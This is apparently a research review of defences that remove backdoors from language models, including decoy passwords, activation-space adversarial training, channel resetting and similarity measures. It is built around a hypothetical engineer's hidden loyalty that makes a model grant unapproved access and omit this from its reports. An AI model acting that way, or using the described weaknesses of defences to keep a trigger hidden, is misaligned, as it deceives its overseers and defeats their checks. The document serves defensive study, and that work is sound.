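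The company could instead penalise the hidden response, but the model may then give another wrong one. Lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of the others, and Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) warn in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* that the trigger can end up producing a different class. They train the model to give the same output with and without the trigger, but offer no guarantee for triggers outside the training set.

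Even training with the exact password can fail if the company puts it in the wrong prompts. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted a backdoor that inserted a secret key into code only when the prompt contained the trigger and asked for code. After overwriting with 100 general instructions that included the exact trigger, the backdoor still worked 84% to 92% of the time. The same procedure reduced the success rate to 1% or less for backdoors that also fired on general instructions. The code backdoor probably survived because the model already answered general instructions correctly even with the trigger, so there was almost nothing to correct.

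Kim and colleagues removed the code backdoor completely by editing the weights. They measured how the trigger shifts the model's average activations on coding prompts, then changed the weights so that the trigger no longer causes that shift. The overwriting never used coding prompts, so the comparison does not show that editing itself works better.

A secret loyalty would raise the same difficulty. The engineer's model may do nothing unusual after reading q7RmX2vKe9Tz in a file unrelated to the director. The company would have to place the password in tasks where the model could help the director, but the company does not know who the director is.

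### SANDE: a learned stand-in

Li and colleagues also developed SANDE, a method for a defender who has seen the hidden response but not the trigger. It replaces the trigger with a "parrot prompt", a series of adjustable lists of numbers placed in front of the prompt, where the embeddings of real words would go. The parrot prompt does not have to correspond to any text.

In the first stage, the model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts P to make the hidden response r as probable as possible:

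P* = the P that minimises −average of log p(r | P + x, θ).

In the second stage, P* stays fixed and training adjusts the weights, using the overwriting loss with P* in place of the password:

minimise over θ: −average of log p(y | P* + x, θ).

This training never uses the real trigger, yet the trigger's success rate fell from almost 100% to 0.34% or less. When only the first token of the response was known, the rate still fell to 0.13% or less. SANDE also worked when the trigger produced one of several insults at random. Training against the stand-in may weaken the trigger because they lead to the same words. The models lost some ability, with scores falling by up to eight percentage points on a science test.

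SANDE requires the company to know at least the start of the hidden response, and it assumes that this text opens the answer. Li and colleagues consider this realistic because a backdoor usually reveals its purpose in what the model writes, and would be pointless if it did not. That is true of a backdoor that produces insults, but a secret loyalty is most useful to the director when nobody notices it. It also has no characteristic opening. A report that leaves out an unapproved access grant can begin like any other report, so the company would have nothing to train P on.

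### BEEAR and latent adversarial training

Two methods from 2024 replace the password with a change to the model's activations. They need examples of bad behaviour, but not the attacker's exact words. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) noticed in *BEEAR* that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever else the prompt contains, so they search for a single shift, δ, that makes the model misbehave on many prompts.

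The company supplies prompts x, each with a good answer and a bad one. Write p(y | x, δ, θ) for the probability of answer y when δ is added to the activations at a chosen layer. The objective has two levels:

Inner: δ* = the δ that maximises the average of log p(bad | x, δ, θ) − log p(good | x, δ, θ).

Outer: minimise over θ: −average of log p(good | x, δ*, θ) − average of log p(y′ | x′, θ).

The inner level simulates the attacker by searching, with the weights fixed, for the shift that most favours the bad answers. The outer level keeps that shift fixed and changes the weights until the model gives the good answers anyway. Its second term uses ordinary prompts x′ and answers y′ to preserve the model's usefulness. The method alternates between the two levels because a shift that worked on the old weights may not work on the new ones. Zeng and colleagues stop when a helpfulness score stabilises,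 and a company can apply this rule without knowing the password.

BEEAR was applied at the ninth of 32 layers. For seven backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, the good answers were refusals and the bad answer was the single word "Sure". Attack success rates fell from 76–95% to 0–7.5%. In an eighth model, which wrote insecure code, the number of unsafe programs fell from 8 out of 17 to none. This last result is weaker than it looks, because a model that still failed 16% of the time would pass all 17 tests about one time in twenty, and because the bad examples came from an unused part of the attacker's own data set.

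BEEAR searches among activations, so it doesn't have to guess the password's length and position. Zeng and colleagues also tried training against a 12-token string added to the end of the prompt. This cut the real trigger's success rate to 3% when that trigger was also 12 tokens at the end, but left it at 72% when the trigger was at the start. BEEAR reduced the rate in the second case to 7.5%, and took about six minutes instead of 21 hours.

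Sheshadri and colleagues' latent adversarial training follows the same scheme but finds a separate disturbance for each example. It applies the disturbances at four layers and limits their size. It worked on all five of their backdoored models, where ordinary training had failed. With the real trigger "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" in the prompt, one model's score rose from −10.1 to 2.5, but only to −4.3 with ordinary training. Adding the reconstructed triggers helped a little more.

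The evidence doesn't show that this solves the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*, although Sheshadri and colleagues suggest it does. All five backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and the training data contained examples of harmful answers. The models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of data set, layers and disturbance size.

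An earlier version needs no bad examples, because the inner level looks for disturbances that make the good answers less likely. It would suit a company that has no idea what its model might be hiding, but it is less dependable. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested it on a Llama-2 model with eight planted triggers. Disturbing the inner layers removed the triggers better than disturbing the embeddings with one training data set, but worse with another, although the triggers were the same.

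### Writing examples of disloyalty

To use BEEAR or targeted latent adversarial training on the engineer's model, the company would need examples of disloyal behavior. It could write some, such as a coding task in which the bad answer gives an employee unapproved access and omits this from the report. The inner level would then find a disturbance that makes the model grant the access and conceal it, and the outer level would train the model to resist the disturbance.

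It is uncertain whether this training would affect a loyalty to the director. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if the attacker's aim is far from the behaviour the defender listed, for instance if the attacker wants the model to produce particular web addresses but the defender trains against compliance with harmful requests. The word "Sure" only loosely described what the seven backdoors did, and training against it still worked. But those models had been trained to refuse, so all seven backdoors had to overcome refusal. Favouring the director may not require overcoming any single tendency, and the model could do it in ways that none of the company's examples cover.

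Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective. Ordinary models contain many trigger-like responses, such as switching to Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", and a defender can tell which ones are malicious only by knowing the objective. This is a stronger objection to scanning than to removal. A company that trains against a disturbance does not have to decide whether a particular trigger is malicious, but it still has to specify what the model should do instead and in which situations.

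## Planting decoy passwords and training them out

Davidson's first suggestion is to plant decoy passwords and train them out, so the company would not have to search for the real one. Three research groups have published versions of this procedure. Iwahana and colleagues plant one decoy and train it out. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, plant two decoys that trigger the same harmless response. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, plant six decoys in separate copies of the model, identify the weights that change most, and reset those weights in the original.

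In most of the tests, the hidden backdoor's success rate fell below 10%, usually without much loss of ability. But the hidden backdoors were simple, and it is not fully clear why any of the methods works.

### One decoy that copies the hidden behaviour

Iwahana and colleagues assume that the company knows what kind of misbehaviour the attacker wanted, but not the password. In their main experiments the hidden backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests, so the decoy does the same. Write x for a harmful request, x + k for the same request with the decoy password k in it, b for a harmful answer and r for a refusal. The planting step is

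minimise over θ: −average of log p(b | x + k, θ) − average of log p(r | x, θ).

The first term teaches the model to comply when it sees the decoy. The second teaches it to keep refusing otherwise. Without that term, the fine-tuning could weaken the model's refusals generally, and the company would have a model that complies with everything instead of one with a backdoor. The removal step starts from the planted weights and swaps the answer:

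minimise over θ: −average of log p(r | x + k, θ).

This is the same overwriting that Li, Chen and colleagues used on a known trigger, except that the company has chosen the password itself.

The company can plant the decoy during the original training or afterwards. If it is about to train on data it does not trust, it can mix in examples that teach the decoy, so that the model learns the decoy and any hidden backdoor in the same run. If it starts to suspect its engineer only after the model is finished, it would have to plant the decoy through further training.

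In one experiment on a finished model, the red team had fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests containing the string "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal", each with a harmful answer. The blue team chose "BadMagic" as its decoy. It planted the decoy by training the model on 200 harmful requests that contained it and 200 that did not, then removed it by training the model to refuse 200 requests that contained it. At each stage, the researchers counted how many of 99 harmful test requests the model failed to refuse.

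| Stage | With the hidden string | With BadMagic | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| As received | 83 | 33 | 5 |
| After planting | 80 | 78 | 6 |
| After removal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hidden string's attack success rate fell from 83.84% to 1.01%, although none of the blue team's examples contained the string. Both rounds of training used LoRA and together took just under eight minutes on one graphics processor. The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions rose from 5.30 to 5.44 out of ten.

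Planting alone hardly affected the hidden backdoor, and merely undoing the planting would have left that backdoor intact. The removal must therefore have also weakened something that the hidden backdoor already relied on. Planting first may help because it gives the removal training more to correct, but this is a guess, because Iwahana and colleagues do not report a run that skipped the planting. Before planting, the model already refused two-thirds of the requests with BadMagic, so many of the removal examples would have produced only small gradients. After planting, it refused about a fifth.

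The 33 failures in the first row are odd, since nobody had yet trained the model on BadMagic. The hidden backdoor apparently responded to other strange strings too, so some of the transfer may come from the model confusing the two strings. But that can't explain all of the transfer. When the hidden trigger was Shakespearean style or a certain sentence structure, BadMagic had little effect before planting (9% and 5%), yet removing it still cut the hidden triggers' success rates from 93% to 7% and from 78% to 2%.

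One failure in 99 requests is also a rough measurement, because a true failure rate of 4.7% would still produce one failure or none in about one of every twenty such tests. But the model failed just as often without a trigger, so the remaining failure may be unrelated to the hidden string.

The researchers ran each experiment only once, and backdoors faded and returned unpredictably in the attempt to repeat *Sleeper Agents*, so any one result would be weak evidence on its own. But they tried 54 combinations of three models, three kinds of hidden trigger, three kinds of decoy and both planting times, and the highest success rate after removal was 7%. Luck is not a plausible explanation for such consistent results, but a flaw common to all 54 runs could be, since they all used the same hidden behaviour and scoring method.

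### Comparison with other defences

Iwahana and colleagues ran five other defences on the same backdoored Llama models. Clean fine-tuning trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, without a decoy. Pruning set the smaller half of the LoRA parameters to zero, and quantisation rounded the weights to 4-bit precision. CROW penalises abrupt changes between layers, and BEEAR trains against a simulated shift in the activations.

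| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Quantisation | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| One decoy | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

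Only BEEAR came close on the random string, and it wrecked the model in the process, cutting its helpfulness to 1.59.

The comparison probably makes the decoy method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers mostly used default settings for the other defences instead of tuning them. For instance, they ran CROW at a learning rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the rate in its original implementation. Li and Kim found that CROW became much less effective when they lowered its learning rate to normal values, so it would probably have done better in this table at its intended rate. They also found that plain fine-tuning at CROW's high rate reduced attack success considerably. CROW's impressive original results may therefore owe a good deal to the learning rate and less to the penalty.

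### Whether the model only refuses more

Every removal example in these experiments ended in a refusal. A model that had only learned to refuse harmful requests more firmly would also score close to zero, but firmer refusals would not help against a backdoor that does something else, such as favouring a director.

The clean fine-tuning row is a partial test of this. Training the model to refuse, without any decoy, cut the rate for the sentence-structure trigger from 78% to 24%, so it may account for most of the improvement there. It did far less against the random string and almost nothing against the Shakespearean style, where the rate fell from 93% to 88%, while the decoy method cut it to 7%. However, the decoy model had two rounds of training, both including refusals, and the other model had one, so longer clean fine-tuning might close some of the gap.

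The model could also have learned to refuse harmful requests that contain something strange, or even any request that does. The helpfulness test would not reveal this, because its questions contained no triggers. Refusing harmless requests for this reason would be a nuisance in a coding model, since source code is full of random-looking strings such as keys and file hashes. A company could check for this by adding unfamiliar strings to harmless requests and counting the refusals.

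The best evidence against the refusal explanation comes from tasks where refusing is the wrong response. In one task, the hidden password made the model give wrong answers to maths problems, and the training examples used to remove this behaviour paired the decoy password with correct solutions.

| Model | Accuracy with hidden string, before removal | Accuracy with hidden string, after removal | Accuracy with no trigger, before and after |
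|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 70.5% | 69.5%, 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 77.5% | 76%, 72% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 46% | 53.5%, 45.5% |

A model that refused more often would have scored close to zero. In another test, the hidden trigger made Mistral put "You are stupid" before its answers. Removing a decoy with the same effect cut the hidden trigger's success rate from 93–100% to 3% or less. Bouger and colleagues also found that removal carried over when they used ordinary web text as the removal data. So removal can carry over without any refusals in the training data.

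These tests lack a control that the main experiments had. Iwahana and colleagues do not report what happens if the model trains on the same correct solutions or polite answers without the decoy. Some of the recovery might have come from the 747 maths solutions alone. The removal also lowered Mistral's ordinary maths accuracy by eight points, and when the researchers planted the decoy in the finished model, its helpfulness fell by roughly a tenth or more in most cases.

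The researchers' method of counting refusals is another source of error. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. This tends to exaggerate attack success, because an answer can be harmless or useless without containing such a phrase. *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025) reports a success rate of 96.4% against GPT-4 when answers were checked for keywords, but only 69.2% when another model judged whether they were harmful. In the tests described in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a rule-based judge wrongly classed 23% of harmless answers as successful attacks. The true starting rate in the worked example may therefore have been lower than 84%.

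The opposite error matters more for a claim of removal. An answer can contain a refusal phrase and still comply, a limitation that *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) points out in its own keyword judge. A model just trained on 200 refusals might apologise and then give the harmful answer, and the keyword count would include that as a success for the defence. Nothing suggests that this happened often, and the maths results do not depend on keywords, but the 1% figure would be more convincing if someone had read the answers.

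### Several backdoors, full fine-tuning and larger models

A company that suspects one hidden password cannot be sure there is only one. Iwahana and colleagues gave each of three models three hidden backdoors at once, triggered by the random string, the Shakespearean style and the sentence structure, and trained out only the decoy, BadMagic. The hidden triggers' success rates fell from between 57% and 96% to about 4% or less. Before this training, though, Qwen had failed to refuse 42% of harmful requests even without a trigger, so the training was also repairing its refusals in general. The method also worked when the hidden trigger had two parts, "2024" and the random string, at different places in the prompt, with success rates falling from between 32% and 66% to 1% or less.

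Most of these models acquired their backdoors through LoRA, which tends to make backdoors easier to remove. The one test with full fine-tuning used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. There, the hidden backdoors' success rates fell from 82–95% to 2–6%, so the decoy method does not depend on LoRA. But the model's helpfulness, already only about 2 out of 10, dropped by 8–19%. The method also worked on larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where success rates fell from 72–91% to 3% or less and helpfulness rose slightly.

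In all of these harder tests, the model learned the decoy in the same run as the hidden backdoor. Planting the decoy afterward gave similar results in the main experiments, so it may do so here too. But a company that discovered the problem after training a large model with full fine-tuning would have to plant the decoy afterward, and nobody has tested that on such a model.

### Two decoys and one overwritten answer

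Lin and colleagues first posted their method, Locphylax, in October 2025, three months before Davidson's note. The company trains the model to respond to decoy passwords in a new, harmless way, rather than with a copy of the hidden behaviour. It expects the hidden password to start producing the same harmless response, and then trains that response away.

In the main example, the red team had trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and to begin its answer with "Aha" if the prompt contained "Current year 2024". The blue team planted two decoys, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", both of which made the model answer "What can I say". The planting loss is

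L(clean) + L(decoy 1) + L(decoy 2) + α · C.

The first three terms are ordinary losses on clean examples and on examples with each decoy. C is a clustering loss, which pulls together the activations that the two decoys cause in the model's last layer. Write h for those activations on a given input, and μ₁ and μ₂ for their averages over the inputs with each decoy. Then

C = average over decoy 1 of ‖h − μ₁‖² + average over decoy 2 of ‖h − μ₂‖²
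 + average over decoy 1 of ‖h − μ₂‖² + average over decoy 2 of ‖h − μ₁‖².

The top line makes each decoy's activations less spread out, and the bottom line moves each decoy's activations towards the other's average. If V₁ and V₂ are the two averages in the top line, the whole expression simplifies to

C = 2(V₁ + V₂ + ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

C is small when both clusters are tight and their centres are close. The weight α is a power of ten, chosen so that αC is about the same size as the other losses at the start of training. If those losses add up to 3 and C is 400, α is 0.01 and the clustering term contributes 4.

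The hidden password appears nowhere in this loss. Yet Lin and colleagues found that after they planted the decoys, "Current year 2024" also made the model answer "What can I say" in place of "Aha, negative". They call this answer overwriting. In their account, the strong training signal from the decoys takes over whatever the model used for its old backdoor, and the clustering loss makes the takeover more complete. They do not give removal rates with and without the clustering loss, so its contribution is hard to judge.

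Recovery training then pairs inputs containing the decoys with correct answers:

L(recovery) = average loss on (x, y) + average loss on (x + decoy, y).

Here x is a clean input and y is its correct answer. If the hidden password now triggers "What can I say" through the same internal mechanism as the decoys, training the model to answer correctly when it sees a decoy should also make it answer correctly when it sees the password.

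There is some evidence that the decoys and the original trigger work through a common route. The researchers disabled attention heads one at a time by making each attend evenly to all the preceding text. Before the decoys were planted, disabling a single head in the layer that mattered most reduced the original trigger's success by 40% on average. After planting, the reduction was 94%, and the layer that mattered most had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, where the decoys also had their greatest effect. The results were similar in a model that an attacker had poisoned through human feedback, where the important layers shifted from 5 and 11 to 4 and 7. The paper's two-dimensional maps also show the triggers' activations in neighbouring clusters, but this is weaker evidence because such maps can distort distances.

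The next table gives attack success rates before planting and after recovery.

| Hidden trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word ("cf") | 90% → 0.6% | 88% → 7.5% | 98% → 8.3% |
| Phrase ("Current year 2024") | 97% → 9.2% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Several lines of verse | 100% → 7.8% | 94.5% → 1.3% | 100% → 5% |

The average after recovery was 4.4%, and accuracy on clean reviews hardly changed. Length made no consistent difference. Plain fine-tuning on clean reviews left the average at 74%, although it almost eliminated the one-word trigger in Mistral.

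The strongest competing method was Fine-Mixing, which blends the suspect model's weights with its weights from before fine-tuning, then trains briefly on clean data. It left the hidden trigger working about 19% of the time on average. The decoys' lead over it was therefore about 14 percentage points, whereas the paper's abstract gives a minimum of 28.1%. A company with a checkpoint from before the engineer had access could use Fine-Mixing without writing any decoys. Another method, PDB, resembles the master password that Davidson mentions as a fallback. It plants a defensive trigger meant to suppress the hidden one whenever the defender adds it to the input. With PDB, the hidden trigger still worked 32% of the time on average, and every time in one case.

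Locphylax is attractive to a company that has no idea what its engineer's backdoor does, because its decoy response, "What can I say", resembles neither the hidden backdoor's "Aha" nor anything else an attacker would want. Its success seems at odds with the results of Iwahana and colleagues, whose method mostly failed when the decoy and the hidden backdoor had different behaviours. But Locphylax may have had an easier test. Putting "Aha" in front of a one-word answer is about as simple as a backdoor can be, and the clean examples came from the same task the backdoor operated on.

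Lin and colleagues also tested more serious behaviour. For backdoors that an attacker had planted through human feedback or by editing the weights directly, success rates after recovery were between 0% and 8.25%. Next, they built a backdoor that makes the model refuse a harmful request and then comply, to test whether the method depends on the opening words of an answer. Its success rate fell from 96% to zero in Mistral and from 100% to zero in Qwen. But they used only 26 test cases, and a backdoor with a true success rate of 11% would produce no successes in 26 about one time in twenty. Other defences also cut the rate to zero in at least one of the two models, so the backdoor may have been fragile. The researchers do not explain how they judged these answers. They cannot have got such high starting rates from the keyword count they describe for other attacks, because it would have counted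 any answer that opens with "I cannot fulfill your request" as a refusal.

The conference version adds a case in which the method clearly falls short. The hidden trigger was a sentence structure with an adverb at the start, as in "Maliciously, write a script", and it still worked 23% of the time after recovery. Iwahana and colleagues cut the success rate of hidden sentence-structure triggers to about 2% or less with a decoy that copied the behaviour. Their models and training were different, so copying the behaviour may not explain the lower rate.

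### Six decoys and the weights they change

Li and Kim use decoys to find the weights that backdoors depend on. They then discard the models containing the decoys, rather than training the decoys out, and reset those weights in the suspect model, so the model the company ends up using has never contained a decoy. With the other two methods, the company could leave a trace of its own decoy behind.

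Li and Kim began by asking where a backdoor is stored. Each layer of a language model has an attention module and an MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. They took a backdoored Llama-2-7B and undid the changes that the poisoned training had made to one kind of module at a time. The backdoor still worked when they undid the attention changes, but it disappeared when they undid the MLP changes. It usually survived if they undid the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers, and it also survived when they shuffled the changes between layers. The backdoor seems to exist in many redundant copies, so cutting out a few layers would not remove it.

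For each of six decoys, the company therefore fine-tunes two copies of the suspect model. One trains on 500 clean examples plus versions of them that contain the decoy and its misbehaviour. The other trains on the clean examples only. For decoy i, the difference between the resulting weights is

Δᵢ = θᵢ(with decoy) − θᵢ(clean).

Both copies start from the suspect weights, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels the existing backdoor and the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. The difference is mostly the effect of planting a backdoor, so the company does not need a model it knows to be clean.

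The method then scores every channel j in the MLPs, a channel being the group of weights that belongs to one intermediate number:

s(j) = average over i of ‖Δᵢ(j)‖ + λ · average over pairs i, m of max(0, cos(Δᵢ(j), Δₘ(j))).

The size term is large if planting decoys changes the channel a lot, and the agreement term is large if different decoys change it in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01. They reset the suspect model's highest-scoring channels (the top 3% in Llama-2-7B and the top 8% in the 13B model) to random starting values, then repaired the damage by fine-tuning on 200 clean examples.

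The table shows attack success rates when training could change all the weights. The figures for insults and refusals are averages over five ways of planting the hidden backdoor.

| Model and hidden behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW | Resetting channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28% | 30% | 9% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52% | 52% | 24% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 58% | 45% | 40% | 4% |
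| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 82% | 83% | 51% | 7% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusals | 85% | 88% | 68% | 26% |
| CodeLlama-7B, inserted line | 67% | 64% | 24% | 2% |
| CodeLlama-13B, inserted line | 76% | 71% | 25% | 3% |

The CodeLlama backdoors, which add a line such as print("pwned") to a program, are the closest to the engineer's backdoor, though they don't require the model to judge whom to help. The average success rates for the insult backdoors were modest even before the method was applied because some of them barely worked. The method left all five refusal backdoors in the 13B model working between 19% and 32% of the time, which would be a failure for any company worried about a password spreading.

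Li and Kim attribute their success to a "backdoor signature" common to different backdoors, but their own tests only partly support this. On a refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B that initially worked 100% of the time, choosing channels by the size term alone cut the success rate to 10.3%, using both terms cut it to 10.7%, and using the agreement term alone cut it only to 77%. Adding the agreement term did not improve removal, though it seemed to preserve slightly more ability. The choice of channels does matter, since zeroing randomly selected ones left a similar backdoor working 91% of the time. Using several decoys also helped. The success rate after treatment was 41% with one decoy and 11% with six, and using more than five made little difference. On this evidence, Davidson's ten passwords would be more than enough, at least for this method and a backdoor this simple.

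A company that didn't know the password would have trouble choosing how many channels to reset. The researchers knew it, so they could measure how often the backdoor still worked at each setting. In Llama-2-7B, one insult backdoor still worked 6% of the time after they reset 1% of the channels, and 2.5% of the time after they reset 3%, but the model began to lose general ability when they reset more than 5%. The best percentage differed between models and tasks, and Mistral also needed changes to its attention modules. When the researchers could alter only a LoRA adapter, resetting two attention heads along with the MLP channels left a success rate of 53%, and resetting eight heads left 8%.

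The company would also need to know roughly what the backdoor does. Although the paper's title describes purification "without prior knowledge", and the method varies the decoys' behaviour as well as their passwords, the decoys in the published example behave much like the hidden backdoor. The backdoor says "You are stupid!" and the decoys say things like "You are garbage!" and "You're worthless!". Channels that Li and Kim found with insult decoys were of little use against a refusal backdoor, and they conclude that the decoys must come from the same domain as the hidden behaviour. The company can make up six passwords in a minute, but it would have to decide what disloyalty to the company looks like before writing the training examples to go with them.

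## Choosing decoys whose removal carries over to the unknown password

Before writing any training examples, the company must decide what its decoys should make the model do, what they should look like and how many it needs. It cannot test these choices on the hidden password, so it has to rely on experiments in which the researchers knew every password. Those experiments all show that removing one backdoor can remove another, but their results conflict on how similar the two backdoors have to be.

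### Abilities behind different passwords

In 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* gave an early sign that a model does not keep its passwords separate. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. To test whether fine-tuning could bring out the hidden ability, they then trained these locked models on good answers without using the password. On tasks that require long answers, such as writing code, a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the ability.

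Some of the models had a different password for each subject. Training such a model on 512 good answers from one subject usually unlocked the other subjects about as well as training on 512 drawn from all the subjects. This worked between branches of maths and between maths and programming, but less evenly across the subjects of a multiple-choice test.

These models had weaker locks than models with a single password, doing somewhat better without the password and somewhat worse with it, so some of the unlocking may be due to the weaker locks. A more important difference from the company's problem is that the good answers corrected the models' default behaviour, whereas the engineer's model already behaves well by default. The result shows that behaviours behind different passwords can change together, but not that training on one password removes the response to another.

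### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

Bouger and colleagues tested that directly with eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The behaviours came in four pairs: two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text describe something positive or negative, two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two changed the text to all capitals or all lowercase.

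The researchers used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. In the Llama and Qwen models, they planted all the backdoors in one run, with about 500 examples of each trigger. They then trained separate copies of each model to ignore a single trigger, using the same 20-step runs that had left every backdoor intact when the text was clean. Each removal run contained about 205 texts with the trigger, almost the same number as Iwahana and colleagues used to remove their decoy.

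In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing either letter-case backdoor or the German backdoor also removed the French one. Removing language backdoors also removed letter-case ones. Removing the "BOB" backdoor, however, left the French one almost unchanged. The model lost little ability through these removals, scoring no more than 0.7 points lower on three standard tests than a copy trained only on clean text.

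In every model, the fixed sentences behaved differently from the other backdoors. They still appeared almost every time after the researchers removed a backdoor from any other pair, although removing a fixed sentence weakened some of the other backdoors. The two fixed sentences were nearly identical, but they did not affect each other equally.

Removal can therefore carry over between backdoors with different behaviours, and similar behaviours do not guarantee that it will. Writing in French and writing in capitals are different behaviours, but in both cases the model continues the same passage in another form. Writing "MY NAME IS BOB" means abandoning the passage, which may be why that backdoor survived. Bouger and colleagues suggest that backdoors that produce a fixed sentence rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor would then disturb parts of the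 model that other backdoors use, but removing those other backdoors would not disturb enough of the parts that produce the sentence. If they are right, the company should choose decoys that are hard to remove.

The Gaperon models come closest to the company's situation, in which the engineer's password would already be in the model when the company planted its decoys. Gaperon's developers planted the French and German triggers during the original pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later. Removing either language backdoor removed the other. In the larger model, removing the small-letters backdoor, one of the six added later, also weakened both language backdoors.

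Removing an old password may still take more data than removing a recent one. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, small models that learned their lock from scratch needed two to four times as many good answers to unlock as models that learned it through fine-tuning.

Bouger and colleagues also varied the removal training, using the French and positive-text backdoors in the larger Llama model. Raising the share of texts that contained the trigger increased transfer steeply at first and then more slowly. Raising the learning rate increased transfer throughout the range they tried. A company can easily adjust both settings, although a high learning rate tends to make the model somewhat less capable.

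### Cross Activation Shift Distance

To explain why some removals carry over and others do not, Bouger and colleagues compared what each removal changes inside the model. They looked at every attention head and every MLP, and measured how far its activations moved between the model before removal and the model after it. For a component c, the shift is

s(c) = average over texts of [1 − cos(h_before(c), h_after(c))],

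where h(c) is the component's list of activations at the last position in the text. The shift is 0 if training has not changed the direction of the activations.

Suppose the question is whether removing the German backdoor resembles removing the French one. The researchers run both of the resulting models on texts that contain the French trigger and compute

CASD = sum over c of |s_German(c) − s_French(c)|.

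CASD (Cross Activation Shift Distance) is small if, on those texts, training against the German trigger changed each component about as much as training against the French trigger did.

The following numbers are invented, for a model with only three components.

| Component | Shift from removing French | Shift from removing German | Shift from removing "BOB" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
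| Attention head 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| MLP | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The distance between the German and French removals is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.17. Between the "BOB" and French removals it is 0.35 + 0 + 0.50 = 0.85. Before any removal training, all the shifts are zero, so both runs start at a distance of 0.40 + 0.10 + 0.60 = 1.10 from the French removal. The German run ends close to the French removal, while the "BOB" run moves only a little closer to it.

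A real model has far more components (about 1,050 in the larger Llama model), so its distances are in the hundreds. The removals that also eliminated the French backdoor ended at a distance below 300, and the others stayed higher.

Bouger and colleagues measured the relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a smaller distance always goes with a lower attack success rate. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models.

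As the distance shrank, the success rate stayed high until the distance reached a critical value, then dropped sharply. This may be partly because the model always wrote its most probable next token, which would hide a gradual weakening, much as in clean training. A company that stopped its removal training slightly too early could therefore leave the engineer's password working almost perfectly.

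The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Each training step counts as a data point, and in a successful run the distance and the success rate both fall during training. The researchers also measure the distance on texts with the French trigger. A model that has stopped switching to French on those texts will have activations more like those of the model trained directly to stop, so a small distance may be a result of successful transfer rather than its cause.

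CASD also doesn't measure direction, so two removals that changed a component by the same amount in opposite directions would count as identical. The correlation also depends on the choice of formula. Measuring the shifts by straight-line distance lowered it from 0.90 to 0.73 in the larger Qwen model.

The company could not use CASD to choose its decoys, because calculating it for the engineer's password would require texts containing q7RmX2vKe9Tz and a copy of the model trained to ignore that string. But researchers could use CASD in model organisms to learn which kinds of decoys tend to work.

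### Trigger-activated change

Iwahana and colleagues measured something else, namely how a trigger alters the activations within a single model. Write h(l, x) for the activations at layer l when the model reads prompt x, and x + k for the same prompt with trigger k. The trigger-activated change is

TAC(l, k) = average over x of [h(l, x + k) − h(l, x)].

Subtracting h(l, x) removes most of what depends on the prompt and leaves the effect of the trigger. The researchers averaged over 50 prompts and used cosine similarity to compare the changes from two triggers. Unlike CASD, this measure keeps the direction of the change.

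From the middle layers onward, the cosine similarity between two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, was 0.8 to 1.0. For two triggers of different types, it was often 0.6 to 0.8. Similarity varied much more in the early layers, where the model is still processing the wording.

The activation changes could be similar only because the triggers lead to similar answers. Iwahana and colleagues checked this in two ways, using the decoy "BadMagic" and the hidden random string. They first looked for prompts on which the two triggers produced clearly different answers, such as a description of a script from one and code from the other. The activation changes were still similar on these prompts, but only 4 of 99 qualified.

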